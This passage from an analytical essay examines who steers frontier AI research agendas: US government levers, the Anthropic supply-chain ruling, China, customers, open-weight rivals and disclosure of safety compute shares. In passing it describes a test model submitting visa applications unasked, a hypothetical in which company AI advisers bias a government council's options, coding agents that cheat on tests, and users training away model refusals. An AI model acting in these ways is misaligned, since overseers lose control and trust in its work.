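Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can replace directors who oppose them, but they still have to obey the law. No federal statute gives an American official a general power to decide what a frontier company researches. Officials have several narrower powers, most of which Congress created for other purposes, such as supplying an army or keeping weapon designs secret. State and EU safety laws require companies to take precautions but don't determine which projects they pursue.

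### Requests and warnings

An official needs no special authority to ask a company to drop a project. The company can refuse, but it may comply because it wants the government's business or fears its regulators.

In October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that works largely in this way. It is under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and takes its name from Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* quotes Trump describing its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out that the announcement gave no indication of the group's authority. The announcement also gave the group no role in enforcing the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that six companies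 had just signed.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. Since the force is still considering such a duty, it presumably can't impose one itself. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Alina Maria Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

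The same week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their other jobs make the warning hard to ignore, because a company that dismisses the task force may later need something from one of them. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving customers, and Emil Michael is the undersecretary of defence for research and engineering.

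According to El Cronista, Clayton has compared the force's approach to that of financial regulators, who developed ways of modelling risk with the firms they supervised. Those regulators could use statutory powers if the talks failed. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorisation.

So far, the force has concentrated on how AI systems behave. Its first case, Stan reports, concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. When officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, they set dates for companies to hire auditors and introduce internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported commitments determines which technology a company works on first.

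The government also sees new models late, when developers have already decided what to build and may have used the models in their own research for months. Under an order Trump signed in June, developers can volunteer to give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order creates a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

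### Buying and funding research

Governments have long directed research by paying for it. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI at the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. He ordered the energy secretary to list at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance, in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy. He also called for a shared platform of supercomputers, data and AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate research.

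The energy secretary can therefore set an agenda for automated research at the national laboratories. The order doesn't let him assign that work to OpenAI or Google, which take part by agreement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) later directed him to also use the mission to develop AI for national security, again through partnerships with companies.

The mission does not change a company's own research agenda, but it could weaken the company's bargaining power by giving hospitals and other customers a public alternative. That alternative would be less independent if the laboratory relied on the company's model to produce it.

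The government is also a large customer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the defence department's classified networks. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

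Those conditions apply to what the government buys. A supplier could stop research on a military model's successor without breaking the rule against disabling the current one. But a company that depends on defence contracts has a strong reason to research what the department wants.

### The defence department and Anthropic

Anthropic has already refused a government demand over how its model could be used. It held a $200 million contract with the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that the department demanded "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

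On 3 March 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. His department ordered the removal of the company's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts.

The first statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that it didn't cover a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

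The second statute covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that the supplier's motive didn't matter, and that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might not work as expected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

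By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the second ruling, but the exclusion remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the government may now be able to use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

The dispute was about permitted uses, and nobody ordered Anthropic to start or stop a research project. But the majority treated the way Anthropic trained its model as grounds for excluding it. Other companies may now hesitate to train restrictions into their models if an important customer dislikes them, or to research ways to make those restrictions harder to remove.

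Anthropic could afford to refuse. The contract was worth about 1.2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although the ban on contractors probably cost it other business. A small company that earned most of its income from defence would have had much less choice.

### Chips, electricity and secrecy

Automated research needs chips and electricity, so a government that can withhold either can limit how much of it happens. American export law lets the Commerce Department refuse licences to sell advanced chips abroad, and since 2022 Washington has used this power to hold back Chinese AI companies. The power doesn't cover chips that an American company buys for use at home. State and local authorities approve most power plants and data centres. They can block a site, but normally have no say in what its computers will work on.

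Rationing chips would in any case be a crude way to set a research agenda, because the company would still decide how to divide its effort. In the earlier arrival-time example, where 20% of effort goes to a defence and 5% to a weapon, halving total effort would delay the defence from 3 years to 5.5 and the weapon from 6.25 years to 12.25. The defence would still come first if the company kept the same shares, but a less responsible company could protect the weapon project and make all its cuts elsewhere.

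Secrecy orders control what happens to a result after someone has found it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. The order lasts up to a year, the office can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978, the office issued one to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device. The office withdrew the order after protests.

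No order of this kind is publicly known to cover a frontier company's training methods, but a company that received one would have to keep it secret. The Act works through patent applications, so AI companies can easily avoid it by keeping their best methods as trade secrets. The law on nuclear weapons goes further and makes certain design information secret no matter who produces it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

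Such a law might keep a dangerous method away from other countries, but the company could continue the research. The law would also mean that fewer people know about the work, so it would be less likely that somebody reports a problem.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the US law that comes closest to letting a president direct a company's work. It lets the government make a company fill government orders first when national defence requires it, and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

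In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to require reports from companies training models above a certain amount of compute. The order gave officials information about what the companies were doing but no power to change it. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The closest anyone has come to using the Act to change a model was in February 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the defence department had threatened both to invoke it to remove Claude's restrictions and to declare the company a security risk. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential and the other treated it as dangerous. The department chose to exclude Anthropic, so no court had to decide whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model.

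The text of the Commerce Department's regulations suggests a limit. A supplier can reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A company that sells access to a model would probably have to serve the government first, but it would have a better argument for refusing to hand over an automated researcher that it had only used internally.

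The power to allocate facilities is broader, and a president might try to use it to reserve data centres for defence research. The company would keep its staff and methods but lose control over part of its compute, and therefore over part of its research agenda. A court would probably have to decide whether the Act allows this.

### A state-run project

A government could also take over a frontier company or build its own. The president would need Congress to authorize a takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At its November offering price, Anthropic alone would cost about $1.1 trillion.

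Building a public laboratory would raise fewer legal problems. The White House memorandum already allows national security agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products don't suit them. It also calls for a plan to commission secure computing facilities if Congress funds them. These measures fall far short of a state-run frontier laboratory, but an administration that wanted one could build on them.

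A company's former executives might still decide a great deal after nationalisation, even though the company would formally have no authority. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with an invented scenario in which the US government combines all American AI development under a council of officials and company leaders. One company, Apex, has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, AI systems built by Apex and another company draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options in ways that favour the companies' interests.

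The scenario is deliberately simplified, but the mechanism is plausible. The council would be in a similar position to Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who could only accept or reject what the superintendent proposed. But it would also rely on the company to explain what would happen if it said no. A government that wanted to set the agenda itself would need its own technical staff, and probably AI systems that the companies hadn't built.

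### China

China's government has more influence over its companies and uses several of these methods at once. In 2017, its science ministry chose Baidu to lead national work on self-driving cars, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. That is unusually direct agenda-setting by American standards, although each company was already active in its field. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 gave priority to using AI in science and industry and set targets for how widely people should use it.

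The state also has a say in how some companies are run. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. Few Chinese executives would treat this fund like an ordinary 1% shareholder, who would normally have almost no influence.

Even so, the state doesn't appear to choose every research project. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public and expressly exclude research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. Like Washington's early-access scheme, they apply close to release. Officials can still intervene informally, and outsiders learn of this mainly through the press.

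One such report shows that a government can change how a company does its research without getting the result it wants. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, to train its next model on chips from Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the problems delayed the model.

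### Voters and courts

The main argument for government control is that officials answer to the public, while most people affected by a frontier company's research never had a vote on who runs the company. The White House memorandum makes a version of this argument, describing a chain of accountability that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders. Michael welcomed the ruling against Anthropic on similar grounds, saying that private companies should not insert their opinions into the chain of command.

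The Anthropic dispute gives this argument some support. Hegseth had to state his reasons, two courts examined them, and one struck down part of what he had done. If Zuckerberg cancelled a research programme at Meta, nobody outside the company could demand a written explanation or appeal to a judge.

But the appeal took almost seven months, longer than the 180 days the department had allowed for removing Anthropic's products. A company with enough automated researchers could finish a project in less time than that, so the project may already be done when a court decides whether an official had authority over it.

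Voters take even longer. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, and he thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and he thinks they could probably get them. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

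Wiblin expects more from measures with support in both parties, such as protection for whistleblowers, and from bills that Congress has to pass every year. But these polls would give limited guidance even to a Congress that closely followed public opinion, because they show that people want AI to slow down but not whether they would put vaccines ahead of better coding models.

### When nobody is left to refuse

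The main argument against government control is that governments also have armies and police. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that the checks on those powers are already weak and that AI could weaken them further. Much of the work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access or expertise to supervise it. Companies can't easily watch for abuse either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

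One remaining check on a government is that its officials can refuse orders or stall. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. An AI system trained to obey its commander would not have refused. Large bureaucracies also slow leaders down by being inefficient, and automation could remove that obstacle too.

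This is the earlier problem of chief executives who no longer need their staff's cooperation, but with much more at stake. Like a chief executive, a government that controls automated researchers can develop a surveillance system, but it can also use that system on its opponents and arrest them. Forethought accepts that automation weakens internal checks at companies too, but considers governments a special problem because of their size and their monopoly on legitimate force.

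The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of its scientists helped found the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control. They could do so because the government had needed them and they understood what they had built. A state-run project staffed by automated researchers might have very few people in that position.

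Forethought itself points out in reply that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, since they leave records that other AI systems can check. Governments could also require systems that follow the law instead of simply obeying orders. Forethought wants someone to write a plan for any government-run AI project in advance, with outside audits, a board representing several groups and an expiry date, because officials will probably design the project during a crisis and use whatever plan is available.

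These safeguards would help, but the government would have to accept them while it still had a reason to. Wartime leaders kept the Manhattan Project secret from voters and most of Congress, and had little interest in changing that. A president who believed China was about to pull ahead might have as little interest in audits.

The danger depends a great deal on whether the government can only forbid research or can also direct it. A law against designing certain weapons would keep them off every company's agenda without putting any automated researchers under a president's command. The arrival-time model suggests that when research effort is abundant, keeping such weapons off the agenda matters most. Public funding could then support vaccines and cyber defences that companies neglect. A government could get much of the benefit of setting the agenda this way without owning a frontier laboratory,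 provided the ban also covered its own classified research and someone outside the executive branch could inspect that research.

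## How much do customers and competitors choose?

A drug company that wants automated researchers to look for a new antibiotic can rent them from a frontier company. The drug company, as the customer, then sets the agenda for that piece of research. It picks the disease, writes the instructions, reads the results and decides what to try next.

But the frontier company sets the terms. Its price determines whether the customer can afford ten agents or a thousand. Its rate limits cap how much a customer can use in an hour or a week, and it can tighten them when chips are short. It can train a model to refuse whole subjects, possibly including some of the microbiology the drug company needs. Its choice of which models to sell probably matters most, because a customer can raise money or wait for a rate limit to reset but can't rent a model that nobody offers.

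Customers also influence what a frontier company researches for itself through what they choose to pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agentic tasks with raising Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. That revenue gives the company a strong reason to research better coding models. But only those who pay have this influence, and the people a new weapon would endanger do not pay companies to avoid researching it.

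### Sold to some customers, or to none

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic kept it off general sale and offered access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic thus chose both the customers and, broadly, the subject of their research. Giving defenders access first was a form of differential technological development. Anthropic also used the model on a problem of its own choosing, spending $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography (Willison 2026).

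OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

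There is a good case for such limits on cyber tools, because a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can help a criminal find them just as easily. But the limits also let the company decide who counts as a defender. For example, a bank that wants to test its own network with the full version of Astra must first persuade OpenAI to give it access.

Mathematics is a useful comparison because very few proofs are dangerous. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model that outsiders could not use. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of results. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces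 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

Outsiders couldn't put their own problems to the model because OpenAI wasn't selling it, though the company says it is working to release it responsibly. Price doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If every failed attempt used as much, each group of results would take about 32 hours (4,000 × 3 / 372), which many mathematics departments could afford.

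Outsiders also could not repeat what OpenAI had done. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company withheld its prompts, although its advisory group had recommended publishing them. It also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat as unverified any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt, until people can use the model to replicate the results.

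Mathematicians might also have asked for something different. OpenAI wanted an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down, and in September it announced one. Many mathematicians wanted to know why the answer was true. Those quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 dense pages. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their field.

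OpenAI responded by setting up the advisory group, but NPR reports that the group has no say over the pace of the company's internal work on mathematics. On 26 October, the company announced three more results, in mathematics, computing and physics. It plans to publish the mathematics and let researchers explain it, and to form outside groups to examine the other two, according to Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT*. Outsiders have gained some influence over how OpenAI presents its discoveries, but OpenAI still picks the problems. It also isn't the only company to keep its best mathematical model unreleased. Anthropic and Google have reported advances too, at least one from an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

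However, OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, according to its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This lets far more people choose problems than work in OpenAI's research teams, although they have to use weaker models than OpenAI uses itself.

### How much computing capacity customers direct

The way compute is split gives a rough upper limit on how much research customers can direct. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier companies or laboratories used in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) suggests that 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide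 that month, depending on how long new chips take to install. Dividing each estimate by the worldwide total gives these shares.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6–8% |
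| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38–51% |

The shares are consistent with the newsletter's own estimates of 10 to 15% for OpenAI and probably under half for all five. The shares are less precise than they look, since Google DeepMind's figure alone could range from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

OpenAI divides its compute between serving users and its own research and development, which includes training models. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for users, so research and development took nearly three quarters. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates a roughly even split, though its separate analysis of OpenAI's finances assumes that about 40% went to users. On these figures, OpenAI's users accounted for roughly 4 to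 7% of the world's AI compute.

Customers used only part of that compute for research. OpenAI has around a billion users, and the estimate includes everyday uses such as recipes and school essays. Half is so an upper limit on the share of OpenAI's compute that customers could have used to direct research, and the true share may be far smaller. The executives who split compute between research and products can also change that limit whenever they like.

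All these figures are about a year old, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026, so the split could have moved either way since. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, has the leading company shifting compute towards automated research in 2027 and leaving about a fifth for outside users. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from 2024 to 2025. Research's share of its compute fell because demand from users grew even faster, though its spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

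More than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five developers. A customer could rent some of it and run a model that no frontier company controls. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they can set conditions too. The share available to everyone else could also shrink. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and that their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. They would then have about 80% within five years.

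### How far behind the competitors are

A customer that one company turns away can try another, or wait for an open-weight model, which anyone with enough compute can download and run. The developer of such a model can't raise its price later or cut off a user who already has a copy, and users can often train away its refusals.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching, the lag is six months.

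Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. The estimate would have missed OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, for example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on particular skills that show longer lags, of six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October) and about seven months on a furniture assembly test (September). These results cover different skills from the general index, so they don't prove that the overall gap has widened.

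A model that never catches the leader can still do a great deal. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap with the leading models has never been smaller. By August, Cloutier and colleagues considered GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from China, capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the models behind Anthropic's commercial success.

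GLM 5.3 can also do some of what the leading companies are trying to restrict. When a browser's developers publish a security fix, anyone can read the corrected code and work out what was wrong before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per attack. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A restricted release like Project Glasswing may therefore give defenders a head start of perhaps half a year, if they use it, but it can't keep the capability away from attackers for good.

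### A rival in the arrival-time model

The earlier arrival-time model, which adds testing time to research time, had only one agenda-setter. This version adds a competitor. As before, a leading company with a million researcher-years of effort a year gives 20% of it to the defence and finishes the defence after 0.75 years. With the same share it could finish the weapon in 0.40 years, but it refuses to build it.

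A million is more realistic than it may sound. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, although an agent may do much less than a human researcher.

Suppose a rival has the same amount of effort but starts four months later, and gives the weapon 20%. The weapon then arrives after

0.33 + 0.25 + 30,000 / 200,000 = 0.73 years,

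about six days before the leader's defence. The leader's refusal has delayed the weapon by four months, and the weapon still comes first. The result is very sensitive to the rival's lag.

| Rival's lag | Weapon arrives | Compared with the defence at 0.75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.65 years | Weapon first by five weeks |
| 4 months | 0.73 years | Weapon first by six days |
| 6 months | 0.90 years | Defence first by eight weeks |
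| 7 months | 0.98 years | Defence first by twelve weeks |

The order changes at a lag of 4.2 months. Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag fall on both sides of that, but the numbers in the model are invented, so this is no reason to think the real threshold is also close to those estimates. In reality too, though, a few months' difference in a competitor's progress could matter more than any decision the leader makes about its own weapon.

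The leader can do better by speeding up the defence. If it moves another 5% of its effort there, the defence arrives after 0.70 years, twelve days before the rival's weapon. If it puts all its effort into the defence, the defence arrives after 0.55 years, just over two months before the weapon. The defence can't arrive in less than half a year, because testing takes that long.

This is why an agenda-setter can hasten a technology more surely than prevent one. A technology arrives when the first developer finishes it, so with *n* developers its arrival time is

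*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ).

One company can lower *T* by finishing before the others. If it refuses, *T* rises only to the next developer's time. A refusal can therefore raise *T* by at most the company's lead over the runner-up, and a company that was going to finish second can't raise it at all. For instance, if the leader had planned to give the weapon only 5% of its effort, it would have taken 0.85 years, and the rival would have finished first anyway.

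Prevention also requires every company to refuse. If five companies decide independently and each is 90% likely to refuse, the chance that all five refuse is 59%.

### When a refusal works

The rival in this example is as large as the leader, but few real competitors are. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was close to OpenAI in compute in December 2025, but the companies behind the leading open-weight models are much smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spends about ten times as much on compute as Z.ai, which makes GLM 5.3, or MiniMax, another Chinese developer. A rival with a tenth of the leader's effort and a four-month lag would finish the weapon after 2.08 years, well over a year after the defence.

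So the four-month lag on its own exaggerates the threat from a small developer. The danger is greater if somebody with a lot of compute, such as a government, downloads a small developer's published model. In the example, the rival must devote at least 180,000 researcher-years a year to the weapon to finish it by the time the defence is ready.

A refusal also gains more time if the leader's advantage grows. This could happen if the speedup from using AI to develop AI starts to compound, or if companies keep their best models for internal use, where competitors can't train on the outputs. If two companies ended up with 80% of the world's AI compute, an agreement between them might come close to preventing a technology that needed a huge research effort. This would solve the coordination problem because very few people would have a choice.

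Competitors may also copy the leader's agenda instead of choosing their own, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, had been solved. Inspired partly by the rumours, it set its internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. The model's agents had a Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agent started.

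OpenAI chose to do this, but a competitor's apparent success influenced what it chose and when. Customers reveal their research agenda to a company whenever they use its agents. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to his Codex sessions or had been trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that the company didn't answer when he asked again about training. This doesn't show that OpenAI used his work, but a drug company with a promising idea may reasonably want a clear answer before it rents automated researchers from a possible competitor.

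A leader's refusal to work on a weapon can be more effective when rivals copy the leader. If rivals start on a weapon only after they see the leader working on it, a leader that never starts may delay them by much more than four months. Rivals that go ahead anyway also can't learn from the leader's experiments. Epoch AI points out that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work, and that followers can skip some of these once another company has the results.

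This works best if the leader keeps quiet, because a company that announces it could now build a weapon but has decided not to also tells every competitor that the weapon is probably feasible. The rumours that reached OpenAI in September contained little more than this kind of information.

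## Would publishing how research effort is divided reveal who is steering what?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Its work was part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. The commitment was fairly specific for a public promise of this kind, but nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

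OpenAI promised one team 20% of its computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less. When the team asked for extra compute between reviews, leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the others who took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of the team's leaders were leaving.

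Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026, Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reported that the team had received only around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Even these figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the promised compute in the fourth year. On the last reading, a team with 1 to 2% would have been on schedule when OpenAI closed it.

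The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, so the team was due 20 over four years, or five a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would be 5%, then 2.5%, 1.25% and about 0.6%. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given its alignment team less than 1% of the compute it used in the fourth year.

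An outsider would have needed to know the total, the schedule and the team's actual use. Former employees could have supplied some of this, but OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman later said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change the paperwork.

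### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Frontier companies now publish more about their research. In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on how it divides compute, along with measures of automation and of how well it oversees its agents. According to Mint, from 13 to 20 July safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute used for the AI-driven part of that work.

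The two percentages together imply that AI-driven work used no more than about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for AI research, six of them for safety, and AI-driven work used *d* of the 100. Safety then took 0.12*d* units of the AI-driven part, which can't be more than its total of six, so *d* is at most 50. If AI-driven work used 20 units, safety got 2.4 of those (12%) and 3.6 of the other 80 (4.5%). Safety's share was therefore higher in AI-driven research than elsewhere, possibly because large training runs use so much of the remaining compute.

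Journalists have described the 12% in incompatible ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) described it as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work. Mint and Business Today treated the 12% as safety's share of AI-driven research, which is probably right. This confusion is a good reason for companies to print the numerator and denominator next to every percentage.

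A single week is also a small sample. If a company starts a large training run on Monday, its safety share drops even if safety researchers keep all their chips. The week Anthropic measured came before its August pauses, so its research allocation may have looked quite different a month later. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would help.

### What counts as safety work?

Business Today reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative, which presumably means it left doubtful cases out of the safety total. There are likely to be many such cases. For example, training a coding agent not to cheat on its tests makes the agent safer and easier to sell, and tools for looking inside a model can help researchers detect deception or find out why the model is bad at arithmetic.

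Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research. Six go to work that is plainly about safety, and ten go to work with mixed purposes. The company can report a safety share of 6% or 16% depending on where it puts the mixed work. More generally, the share is

(*s* + *wm*) / *T*,

where *s* is the plain safety work, *m* is the mixed work, *T* is the total and *w* is the fraction of mixed work that counts as safety. With *w* = ½, the share is 11%. A company that wanted better headlines could raise *w* from 0 to 1 and announce that it had nearly tripled its commitment to safety, without moving a single chip.

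Now suppose that a year later the plain safety work has fallen to four units and the mixed work has grown to 14. Safety's share has dropped from 6% to 4% by the strict count but risen from 16% to 18% by the generous one. Both counts are correct, but either alone would mislead a reader. If the company published both, the reader could see that work useful to the product had replaced work that only made it safer.

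OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in included work that is hard to classify. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI devoted most of its compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models to testing safety and security improvements. This was arguably safety work, but its purpose was to let the company resume training.

Monitoring raises the same problem. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI says monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If a company's agents use 40 units of compute, monitoring them could use another eight. Counting those eight as safety work would more than double a 6% share. It would also make the safety share rise whenever the company ran more agents, including agents building a more dangerous model.

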